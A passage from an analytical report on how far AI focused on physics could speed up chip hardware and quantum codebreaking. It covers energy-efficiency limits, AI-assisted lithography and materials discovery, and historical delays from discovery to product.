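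Their assumptions about hardware allow a rough estimate of how much time a further improvement would save an attacker. They expect the number of physical qubits on the best machine to double every 1 to 2.5 years. Going from 1,200 qubits to 500,000 takes nearly nine doublings, or roughly 9 to 22 years. Going to 10,000 takes about three doublings, or 3 to 8 years. In both cases they would add 2 to 12 years to make the qubits work reliably as a single machine. A discovery that cut the number of qubits needed tenfold would save 3.3 doublings, or about 3 to 8 years. It would save less if the main obstacle were reliability rather than size.

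Three to eight years is roughly as long as Gershteyn and Alber allow for a whole migration. A physics-only AI might find such an improvement in a code, a qubit or a way of controlling atoms. It could help the defenders much less, since they already have replacement algorithms and mostly need manufacturers to redesign devices and Bitcoin's users to agree on a change.

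## How much physics can still improve chips, and what AI has added

A physics-only AI can speed up hardware only if physics leaves chips room to improve. Engineers often measure that room by energy efficiency, because a chip turns almost all its electricity into heat and fails if it can't shed that heat fast enough. Conventional chips could probably become about 200 times more efficient, and unconventional ones could improve much more. So far AI has helped mostly by speeding up calculations that chipmakers already did. Its searches for new electronic materials have found some real ones, but none that would improve a chip.

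### The least energy a computation can use

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. Two possible states of the hardware become one. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disordered to make up for it, so the bit has to give off heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (about 27°C), the minimum is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per erased bit.

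Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, roughly 250 million times the Landauer energy. No conventional chip could close that whole gap. A single multiplication switches many transistors, and each one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to stay reliable despite random thermal motion. The chip also needs energy to charge the wires that carry the results.

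### What conventional chips have left

Nearly all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They added the two largest energy costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2.$$

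In the first term, $Q_S$ is the energy per switch and $N_T$ is the number of transistors that switch. In the second, $N$ is the number of wires, $L$ is their average length and $V$ is the supply voltage. $C_L$ is a wire's capacitance per unit length, which determines how much charge the wire needs to reach that voltage.

Ho and colleagues considered operations on 4-bit numbers, which use little energy and are precise enough for some AI work. An efficient circuit for multiplying two such numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the lowest plausible value of $N_T$ is about 30. The table compares their ranges with recent chips.

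| Quantity | Recent chips | Range assumed at the limit | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-13}$ joules for a small group of transistors | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules | Smaller transistors, lower voltage |
| Transistors switched per operation | H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle | 30 to 3,000, for 4-bit numbers | Simpler, more specialised circuits |
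| Wire capacitance | 2 picofarads per cm | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | Better insulators, wider spacing |
| Wire length per switched transistor | About 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Finer lithography |
| Supply voltage | About 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Transistors that turn off more sharply |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central result was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits, so a 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy. That puts the limit at $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

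The estimate assumes digital chips that run near room temperature, represent data by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of every switch into heat. Ho and colleagues call it a first pass. They give the Landauer energy at 300 K as $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, omitting the factor $\ln 2$, but their ranges are far too wide for this to matter.

Forethought's later paper *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adopts the 200-fold estimate unchanged as the improvement still possible with the present type of chip. It allows about a millionfold improvement for technology that approaches Landauer's limit. Shankar (2023) gives a much larger figure for microelectronic systems, up to 100-million-fold. To improve that much on a chip like the H100, a new chip would have to do a whole 16-bit operation with the minimum energy needed to erase two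 or three bits. No design that discards information at every step could do this.

The energy efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 50-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 15 years and a 200-fold improvement about 21 years, though newer chips have already achieved some of this gain. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop the hardware feedback loop early on, but they could stop it after seven or eight doublings.

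In 2023, greater energy efficiency would have done little to improve the price-performance of an H100. The chip cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, so even a perfectly efficient H100 would have saved its owner less than a tenth of the total. But if chips became almost free, electricity would account for nearly all of the price of computation. That price could fall only to about an eleventh of its 2023 level unless chips also became more efficient. Efficiency matters sooner to a company that can't get more electricity for its data centre, because chips that use half the energy per computation let it do twice as much work.

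### Which gains need new physics

Designers can make circuits simpler and more specialised without new physics. A slide by the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy shows how reducing control circuitry leaves more room for computation. In Google's second-generation AI chip, computation takes up 39% of the silicon and control 2%, while in an Intel processor core computation takes up 21% and control 30%. Hennessy lists packaging, interconnect and energy optimisation as the current drivers of progress. AI programs that arrange circuit blocks on a chip also count as engineering, because they shorten wires without changing how a transistor or wire works.

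New physics would help most with the supply voltage, because the energy needed to charge wires grows with its square. Halving the voltage would cut that energy to a quarter. Lowering it is difficult because a transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, lowering the voltage on its control plate by 60 millivolts reduces the current tenfold at best, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier. A transistor running on 0.1 volts could reduce its current only about 46-fold, so it would leak heavily. One analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps the leakage down and 0.3 delivers enough current.

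Better-shaped transistors get closer to the 60-millivolt limit, and a channel material that conducts more easily could deliver the same current at a lower voltage. Both use known physics. Going below the limit requires a different mechanism, such as electrons tunnelling through the barrier instead of climbing over it. Another proposal adds a layer of ferroelectric material, which has a built-in electric polarisation that the control voltage can flip. Ho and colleagues exclude ferroelectric devices from their estimate because they save energy in a fundamentally different way.

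Wires have hardly improved in this respect. Their capacitance per centimetre stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, and the industry's roadmap shows no reduction over the following 15 years. The usual insulator, silicon dioxide, has a dielectric constant of about 4, and a vacuum has a constant of 1, so replacing the insulator can cut the capacitance at most about fourfold. Many of the alternatives are too brittle for chip manufacturing. A metal that still conducted well in wires a few nanometres wide would also help, because engineers could pack the wires more tightly without slowing the signals. Finding one is a materials science problem that probably doesn't require a new physical effect.

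Lithography limits how small everything can be. The narrowest line a scanner can print in a dense pattern is about

$$w = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor $k_1$ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. EUV scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the usual aperture of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres, and with 0.55, the aperture of the newest scanners, it is about 6. Larger optics are an engineering problem, if a very hard one. Going much further would take a light source with a shorter wavelength, as well as mirrors that reflect it. A brighter source would also help at the present wavelength, because EUV exposures use so few photons that random variation in their number roughens the printed lines.

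### Hardware outside the conventional limit

The 200-fold limit doesn't apply to some proposed hardware. Photonic hardware, for example, uses light, which is attractive for moving data because a signal in a glass fibre or silicon channel doesn't have to charge a wire. Sending one bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Light is less promising for logic, because a switch needs one signal to control another, and beams of light pass through each other almost unaffected.

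Superconducting logic uses materials that carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. Most such circuits contain niobium and run at about 4 K. Landauer's limit is 75 times lower there than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from 4 K. The minimum total energy is therefore the same as at room temperature, so cooling can't get around the limit. A superconducting computer can save energy only because its circuits waste far less than conventional ones, and real refrigerators use up much of that saving.

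Reversible logic avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so its inputs can't be recovered from its output. The Toffoli gate, which quantum codebreaking uses in such large numbers, discards no information, and applying it a second time restores the original inputs. Hardware built from such gates can also recover the charge on its wires instead of discarding it. If a circuit charges a wire slowly, over a time $t$, the energy lost falls from about $CV^2$ to about

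$$\frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2,$$

where $R$ is the resistance and $C$ the capacitance of the wire. A circuit that runs ten times more slowly then loses a tenth as much energy per operation. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible computing has no known fundamental minimum energy. AMD's Piledriver processor of 2012 used a related method to drive its clock signal and saved 24% of its energy.

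Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents reversible designs as a way forward now that conventional logic is fast approaching its practical limits. The physics of these designs is well understood. Cost is a larger obstacle, so cheaper manufacturing would help reversible computing more than another discovery about heat. If a reversible chip ran ten times more slowly than a conventional one, its owner would need ten of them to do the same work. At the H100's price, buying nine extra chips to save part of a $3,000 electricity bill would make no sense.

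### AI in lithography

An EUV scanner prints lines not much wider than the wavelength of its light, so the light spreads at every edge, rounding corners and shortening lines. Chipmakers compensate by distorting the pattern on the mask, the plate that shapes the light. Their software simulates what a mask would print, measures how far each edge would fall from its intended place, moves the mask edges and tries again. It calculates the brightness at a point $r$ on the wafer from classical optics:

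$$I(r) = \sum_k w_k \left|(O \otimes \Phi_k)(r)\right|^2.$$

$O$ describes the light leaving the mask, and each $\Phi_k$ describes one way the optics blur it. The symbol $\otimes$ means the blur is applied at every point, and the weights $w_k$ set how much each blurred image contributes. The physics is old, but a chip has billions of shapes to correct. A typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time, according to Nvidia.

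In *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster this could be. The team, from Nvidia and the Belgian research institute IMEC, corrected 25 chip patterns with 1.6 billion shapes. Moving the whole calculation from ordinary processors to GPUs made it 34 times faster on average. Earlier attempts gained much less because they moved only the optical simulation, which often takes about half the time, so even an instant simulation would only double the overall speed.

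The team then added a neural network, trained on masks that the conventional method had corrected over 16 rounds. The network predicts the corrected mask for a new pattern, and the software starts from that prediction. This halved the number of rounds and made the calculation another 1.7 times faster, or 57 times faster in total. The software still checks and adjusts the predicted mask using ordinary optics, so a poor prediction would mostly just slow the calculation. The finished masks were as accurate as those made without AI.

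The team also used some of the time it had saved to correct each mask for three focus settings instead of one. IMEC printed the resulting patterns on silicon wafers in the laboratory and photographed them with an electron microscope. The depth of focus, the range of focus settings over which the pattern prints correctly, grew from 59 to 80 nanometres. The average error in the size of printed features fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. AI contributed little to these gains. The masks were better because the software had simulated more conditions, which GPUs made practical.

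Chipmakers also use these methods in production. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was using its GPU software and AI models in lithography. Industry EMEA's *TSMC deploys NVIDIA accelerated computing and AI in fabs* reports a 20% to 50% improvement in cost-effectiveness. This is much less than the 5.7-fold saving that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated for a factory using only ordinary processors. TSMC had begun moving the work to GPUs by 2024, so it may already have had most of the benefit.

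### AI in simulations of transistors and electrons

Chipmakers simulate transistors and manufacturing steps too, so they can reject bad ideas before making wafers. Jeff Wu, who directs this work at TSMC, said in a statement published by Nvidia that Nvidia's GPUs would speed up development by making such simulations cheaper. He credited faster hardware, not AI. Nvidia announced in June that TSMC now uses its technology in production for transistor and process simulation. The announcement also mentions AI models, but it is weak evidence that they have led to better transistors, particularly because Nvidia sells the hardware.

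AI has made a more basic contribution to calculating how electrons behave. Tracking every electron in a material exactly takes far too much computation, so physicists use density functional theory. It works with the electron density $n$, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point, and divides the energy into parts:

$$E[n] = T_s[n] + E_{\text{ext}}[n] + E_H[n] + E_{xc}[n].$$

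The first term is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they didn't interact. The second is their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and the third is the ordinary electrical repulsion between regions of charge. The exchange-correlation energy, $E_{xc}$, covers every other effect of the electrons on one another. An exact formula for it exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so every practical calculation uses an approximation.

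Physicists have usually written these approximations by hand. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala to produce one, using results from slower, more accurate calculations. On GMTKN55, a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of the best hybrid functionals, which need more computation.

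This result is a prediction that agrees with other calculations, and it concerns chemistry, mainly of light elements, not the semiconductors and metals in a chip. The remaining error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, or about 0.12 electronvolts, could still matter a great deal in a chip. If a calculation got an energy barrier wrong by that much, its estimate of how many electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier at room temperature would be off by a factor of about a hundred. But a better functional could eventually improve almost every search for new materials, since most of them use models trained on calculations of this kind.

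### The search for new superconductors

A superconductor that worked at ordinary temperatures could change computing hardware, because chips could use it without refrigeration. AI can screen candidates quickly. Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, trained a model to generate crystal structures and found 773 that are predicted, from calculations, to superconduct above 5 K.

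In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) went on to make some of their candidate materials. Their system, ElementsClaw, combines a network trained on 125 million atomic structures with a language model that reads the scientific literature. The network first picked 1,524 promising materials from about 72,000 known structures. The language model and human checkers found that 158 were known superconductors and 385 had already failed to superconduct, while the rest had no clear record. The team used the known cases to train a classifier, then screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of GPU time and found 68,000 candidates.

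The team's main results were four new superconductors, which it made and measured in the laboratory. Their transition temperatures, below which they superconduct, range from 2.5 to 6.5 K. The best is a compound of zirconium, scandium and rhenium, for which the network's predicted transition temperature was above 9 K. The team also made Zr₂VRe₃, another candidate with a high predicted temperature, but it barely superconducted, probably because its vanadium atoms are magnetic and break up the pairs of electrons that carry the current. The training data didn't include that effect.

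These are real discoveries, and finding them took little computation. But none of the new materials would let a superconducting computer run warmer than present ones do. Physicists have known for most of a century that niobium has a transition temperature of about 9 K. The 68,000 candidates are also much less certain than the four results. When Li and colleagues tested their first network on materials with known results, only 72% of those with the highest predicted temperatures were superconductors, compared with 16% of those with the lowest.

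### A claim of discovery that did not hold up

In November 2023 a team in California reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made dozens of new inorganic materials in a few weeks. A-Lab mixed and heated powders, identified the products from how they scattered X-rays, and changed the recipe if it hadn't made the intended material. *Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026) recounts that other chemists re-examined the results, judged that about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably already known, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

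The main problem was disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own set of positions. In many real materials, two elements share the same positions at random, and the ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. A-Lab could therefore make a known disordered material and report it as a new ordered one.

In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, the original team of Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science. After re-examining the X-ray data by hand, they stood by 36 of 40 reported successes and withdrew the other four as inconclusive. A-Lab was therefore fairly good at making its target materials, but the claim of discovery failed because nobody had checked carefully enough whether those materials were already known.

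A similar problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as a new material that MatterGen had designed and a laboratory had made. A later analysis found that chemists had described the compound in 1971 and that its structure was in MatterGen's training data.

Inácio also tested MatterGen on superconductors. None of the 1,248 structures it generated was at once new, stable and arranged in a way that might make electrons pair up. Inácio works alone at a small company, and his method did not meet one of the criteria he set for it in advance. The method also looks for unconventional superconductors, in which magnetism probably binds the electrons together, so the test provides little evidence about materials like niobium. But unconventional superconductors are the kind of material a chipmaker would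 most like to find. They include the copper oxides, some of which work above the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 K.

### Known physics and new effects

In all these cases AI worked within physics that people already understood. The lithography network predicts the result of an optical calculation, and Skala approximates a quantity that physicists defined in the 1960s. ElementsClaw found new materials that superconduct in much the same way as old ones. This kind of work can still improve chips, because lower voltages, better insulators and finer patterns depend on very large numbers of calculations and trials. Doing these faster would help to use up the 200-fold margin sooner, but this work has not yet produced a mechanism that would raise the limit.

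The training data partly explain this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations their network learned from are unreliable for copper-oxide and iron-based superconductors. A network trained on an approximate theory will usually repeat the theory's errors, so it is least reliable for the materials that would be most surprising. Better functionals may reduce this problem, but Skala's demonstrated accuracy so far is on small molecules, for which physicists have results exact enough to train it.

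Known theory can still lead to major advances. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025) points to hydrogen-rich compounds, which have the highest superconducting transition temperatures yet observed. Physicists calculated that these compounds would superconduct before anyone measured it. The compounds work only under enormous pressure, which rules them out for chips, but a physics-only AI might use known effects to find one that works without it.

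Other classes of superconductor, including the copper oxides and the iron-based materials, were discovered by accident. An AI that runs a laboratory could do far more experiments than people can, and so have more chances to make such discoveries. But it would have to recognise when a sample is not the expected material, which A-Lab often failed to do.

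## How long a physics result takes to reach working chips

Most of the work of making a chip comes after engineers have turned a discovery in physics into a device. The device has to survive the heating, etching and coating that produce the rest of the chip. The engineers also have to raise the yield, the share of devices that work, and check that the devices won't fail after a few years of use. Then a chipmaker has to equip a factory. In four well-documented cases, getting from early research to a product took between nine and 33 years.

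These delays are the best reason to think that people could control how a physics-only AI affects computing hardware. If the AI described a better transistor tomorrow, no AI developer could use it until a chipmaker produced it in volume, and outsiders would probably notice the preparations. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) shows how conspicuous such preparations can be. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Each costs about $350 million, contains parts from some 5,000 suppliers and travels in 40 containers. Governments can bargain with such a company, and the United States did so long before ASML had an EUV machine to sell. When ASML joined an American research programme in 1999, it had to promise to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for its future machines there.

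The argument depends on how hard the delays are to shorten. Even if an AI did all the thinking, people would still need time to build and test things, but the AI might save the time they once spent choosing materials.

### Giant magnetoresistance

A hard disk stores bits as tiny magnetised regions, and its read head detects them because their magnetic fields change the head's electrical resistance. In 1988 Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany found that the resistance of stacks of very thin iron and chromium layers changes unusually strongly in a magnetic field. According to StorageNewsletter's *History (1997): IBM Deskstar 16GP* (2019), this effect, called giant magnetoresistance, had little commercial value at first because the demonstrations relied on extremely strong magnetic fields, temperatures near absolute zero and a way of making films that didn't suit mass production.

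The idea behind the eventual product came almost at once. In the Computer History Museum's *Invention, Development and Commercialization of GMR Heads oral history panel* (2019), members of the IBM team recall that when they tried to patent their design in 1990, they found Grünberg had already sketched it in about ten lines of his 1988 application. The design, called a spin valve, has two magnetic layers. A neighbouring layer fixes the magnetisation of one, while the magnetisation of the other turns with the field from the disk. Current flows more easily when the two magnetisations point the same way. IBM had a spin valve working at room temperature by 1990, and a different IBM group made and measured more than 30,000 combinations of layers, according to the historian McCray (2009).

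Making the device last took most of the next seven years. The layer that held the magnetisation fixed contained manganese and corroded in moist air. It also stopped holding the magnetisation if the head touched the disk. Mustafa Pinarbasi, who worked in IBM's product division, tried nickel oxide instead. He had to find a company willing to supply it in the right form, then develop a new way of depositing it. The new layer held the magnetisation five times as well as the old one, but the heat of later manufacturing steps spoiled it, and he didn't solve that problem until 1996.

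Pinarbasi had asked for a better deposition machine in 1993 and waited about two years for the money. When the machine arrived, his samples got worse. He eventually worked out that stray oxygen in the old machine had been improving the surfaces on either side of the copper layer. Deliberately exposing each surface to oxygen for 30 seconds raised the signal by 30% to 40%. His superior told him to keep this secret, because competitors couldn't discover it by examining the product. Outsiders could see that IBM had a new disk drive but not what made it work, so people who can see a factory may still not know what physics it relies on.

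IBM announced the drive in November 1997. Almost immediately, accelerated ageing tests suggested that the heads would lose sensitivity until too many failed. Engineers then found that the sensitivity levelled off at about 85% of its starting value, and IBM approved the first shipment on 24 December.

Nine years is quick for a new physical effect. A read head is a single sensor, much simpler than a processor, and IBM designed this one to replace the old sensor with as few other changes as possible. Tunnelling magnetoresistance, the next effect used in disk drives, took 30 years, from a prediction in 1974 to a product in 2004.

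### High-k gate insulators

In an ordinary transistor, a thin insulator separates the gate, the plate that controls the current, from the silicon beneath it. The gate works better when its capacitance per unit of area is high:

$$\frac{C}{A} = \frac{k\,\varepsilon_0}{t}.$$

Here $t$ is the thickness of the insulator, $k$ is its dielectric constant and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant of nature. For decades chipmakers raised the capacitance by thinning the silicon dioxide. As the layer approached one nanometre, so many electrons tunnelled through it that chips wasted power and overheated. A material with a higher $k$ could be thicker and still give the same capacitance. The hafnium compounds the industry chose have a dielectric constant six to eight times that of silicon dioxide, so the layer can be thicker by the same factor.

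The industry understood all this by the mid-1990s. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) explains why the change still took until 2007. Researchers at 14 American universities tested hundreds of combinations of insulators and gate materials. The promising insulators had defects that trapped electric charge, which made a transistor's behaviour drift over time. These insulators also didn't work well with the usual silicon gate, so engineers had to find metals to replace it. High temperatures later in production could drive those metals into the insulator, so Intel added the metal after the heating.

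Intel researched the new transistor from about 1996 to 2003, then moved it into development. Its engineers wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2007) that they first had convincing evidence in late 2004 that it would work in the planned generation of chips. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel unveils 45nm chip with high-k, metal gates* (2007) reports a memory test chip in January 2006 and working processors about a year later. The first product went on sale in November 2007.

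AI might have helped more here than in the other three histories, because about seven of the 11 years were spent on research, and much of that was a search through candidate materials. If AI had made the research ten times faster, the whole project would have taken a little under five years. A tenfold speedup is a generous assumption, because researchers still had to make and measure the materials.

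### The FinFET

A FinFET is a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin, with the gate wrapped over its top and sides. The gate controls the current from three directions instead of one, so less leaks through when the transistor is off. The engineering society IEEE credits Hitachi researchers in Japan with the first demonstration, in 1989. Chenming Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea further and named it the FinFET. In 2000 the group predicted that volume production was about ten years away.

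Intel showed a working FinFET processor in May 2011 and, according to EE Journal (2011), planned to be ready for volume production by the end of that year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the first commercial use to 2012, which makes the delay about 23 years.

Much of that time probably passed because nobody needed the device. Flat transistors began to perform badly only when their features shrank below about 25 nanometres, and until then chipmakers had little reason to go to the trouble of carving fins eight nanometres wide. A cleverer researcher in 1990 could have designed a better FinFET, but Intel would still have had little reason to adopt it.

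### EUV lithography

In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images made with what is now called EUV light. His audience didn't believe him. That same year, reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from AT&T, saying that chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. According to *EUV Lithography*, AT&T printed patterns half that size in 1990. The first phone containing an EUV-made chip went on sale 29 years later.

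According to VerWey's history, several things delayed EUV at once. The US Department of Energy stopped paying for its programme in the mid-1990s, so Intel and its partners had to put in $250 million. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next kind of lithography. Meanwhile engineers kept finding ways to print smaller features with the older deep-ultraviolet machines, which made EUV less urgent.

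The machine was also very hard to build. EUV light can't pass through air or glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, and turns them into plasma. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML, says the main challenge was getting the light source to 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010, but its customers didn't sell anything made with EUV until 2019. They had to improve the masks, the light-sensitive coatings and the design software, and each change affected the others. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once predicted volume production for 2006, which he later admitted was 13 years too early.

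Volume production began in 2019 according to Yen in *EUV lithography*, or at the beginning of 2020 according to a timeline from ASML.

### How much of the delay was thinking

| Technology | Research or first demonstration | First product | Delay | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant magnetoresistance | 1988 | 1997 | 9 years | Corrosion, heat damage, waiting for equipment |
| High-k insulators | About 1996 | 2007 | 11 years | Searching for materials, fixing defects, fitting them into production |
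| FinFET | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | Little need while flat transistors worked |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years | Light source, masks and coatings, uneven funding, a workable alternative |

Little of the delay came from a lack of ideas. Grünberg described the spin valve nine years before anyone could buy one, and the basic form of the FinFET was known more than 20 years before it went on sale. An AI would have helped more with the many smaller puzzles that followed, such as why a new machine produced worse samples than an old one. But Pinarbasi could find that answer only by running more samples.

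Better judgement might have saved more time than faster calculation. If an AI had shown convincingly in 1986 that EUV would work and that the industry would need it, serious funding might have come several years earlier. Canon, Nikon and IBM also spent heavily on rival kinds of lithography that they later abandoned. The table includes only technologies that succeeded, but a physics result picked at random is much more likely to resemble the abandoned ones, which never reached a working chip.

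### The growing number of researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the corresponding decline in each researcher's productivity at about 6.8% a year.

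At that rate, research effort takes a little over 42 years to grow 18-fold, and density doubles about 21 times in that period. Each doubling of density therefore took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The feedback argument relies on Davidson and colleagues' estimate for price-performance, which is about the same.

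A comment by the research centre Equitable Growth, in *Must-Read*, questions whether this means that ideas are getting harder to find. After 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did, and it would be odd if that took no more work. This is a fair point about the word "harder", but it matters less for AI, because developers benefit from how many times better a new chip is than the last one.

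If AI supplied the research labour, the 6.8% annual decline would be fairly easy to overcome. A tenfold increase in effective researchers would offset about 34 years of it, if transistor physics allowed progress for that long. Speeding up Moore's law would be harder, because an AI brings no extra laboratories and each trial takes time. IBM began its two final batches of heads in June 1997 and finished them in September. If every trial takes three months, a team can fit only eight successive trials into two years, however many researchers it has. It can test many variants at once, but it can't use what it learns from one trial until the next. Extra AI labour would therefore probably do more to keep chip progress from slowing than to speed it up much.

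### Why the next delays may be shorter

Simulation can replace some of those trials, and chipmakers such as TSMC now run it on faster hardware. It would have helped researchers screen the hundreds of insulators and gate metals they tested by hand. But a simulation can reveal only the effects its makers included, and nobody at IBM would have thought to include the stray oxygen. The ElementsClaw search for superconductors missed vanadium's magnetism for the same reason.

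Some improvements need no new factory. Intel said that its new insulator and gates added only about 3% to the cost of a wafer, although they were the first change to those materials in almost 40 years. The improved masks that Nvidia and IMEC tested in 2026 needed no change to the scanner. Even software improvements take time to adopt. About two years passed between TSMC's move to graphics chips for mask calculations and the announcement that it was also using AI models in lithography.

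Automated laboratories shorten the stage before the factory. A-Lab's claim of discovery did not hold up, but even its corrected results show that it made most of its target materials within weeks. A similar laboratory that deposited thin films could probably repeat IBM's 30,000 combinations far faster than people did. The gain would depend on this stage's share of the total delay, which was about two years out of nine for the spin valve and up to seven out of 11 for high-k insulators. A-Lab made powders, whereas a gate insulator has to work as a film a few nanometres thick, between a metal and silicon, after the rest of the wafer's processing. Physical testing still lags far behind computation. The ElementsClaw team could screen millions of crystals in little more than a day, but it reported making only a handful of materials.

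Money may make the biggest difference. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in exchange for shares and further work on EUV. Anthropic alone spent more than that on computation in the third quarter of 2026. With AI chips in such short supply, a promising new transistor wouldn't sit unused for two decades until someone needed it, and its inventor wouldn't have to wait two years for a machine. Buyers might also accept a product at an earlier stage of development. IBM put its new heads into an expensive, low-volume drive first, so that it could meet demand even if most of the heads failed. A maker of AI chips could do the same, since its customers already pay tens of thousands of dollars for each chip.

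More money doesn't remove every delay. Intel was already funding EUV generously when the light source fell furthest behind schedule. By 2022 the technology worked, and ASML wanted to raise production from 40 machines a year to about 60. But Hofman reports that ASML's suppliers were struggling to expand fast enough.

### What could affect AI, and when

Within two years, a physics-only AI could affect AI chips mainly by improving calculations and settings on existing production lines, for example through better mask corrections or a treatment like the 30-second exposure to oxygen. These gains can be worth having, but the AI would need a chipmaker's confidential data to find them. They would also be the hardest for a regulator to notice, since the factory would look the same from outside.

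A new insulator, a better metal for wires or a new transistor shape could reach chips within ten years if it worked with existing equipment. Intel took about four years to get its high-k transistor from research into a product, and IBM took seven to get from its first working spin valve to a product. With faster research and eager customers, five to ten years from the first good laboratory result seems reasonable. A material that already works in laboratory devices could take less time.

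Anything that requires a new kind of machine or replaces the transistor will probably take longer than ten years. Examples include a light source with a shorter wavelength than EUV and logic built from an undiscovered superconductor. Such results could matter most in the end, and they would leave governments the most time to respond. The estimate would be too long if general AI systems also learned to run the engineering and the factories, because nearly all the delays in the four histories arose in work that a physics-only AI wouldn't do.

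## How far AI has cut the cost of quantum codebreaking

A better circuit for quantum codebreaking reduces the machine size or running time needed as soon as somebody publishes it, whereas a better transistor takes years to reach a chip. Researchers used to spend months improving one part of such a circuit by hand. In 2026, people using AI coding agents, most of them new to quantum computing, made large improvements within weeks. How much closer this brings codebreaking depends on what they improved and what they compared it with. AI has also helped with quantum hardware, but those gains are smaller and harder to test.

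### A contest with an automatic checker

In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues at Google published the resources required by two designs for attacking ECC-256 but withheld the circuits. Gidney, a member of that team, says this led directly to ECDSA.Fail, a public contest on the same calculation that the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened on 30 May.

Entrants worked on one step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. The attack repeats this step many times, and most of its cost lies there. The contest scored each circuit by

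$$S = Q \times T,$$

where $Q$ is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment and $T$ is the average number of Toffoli gates that the circuit carries out per addition. A lower score is better. The score ignores error correction and how many gates can run at once, so it doesn't measure the size or speed of a real machine.

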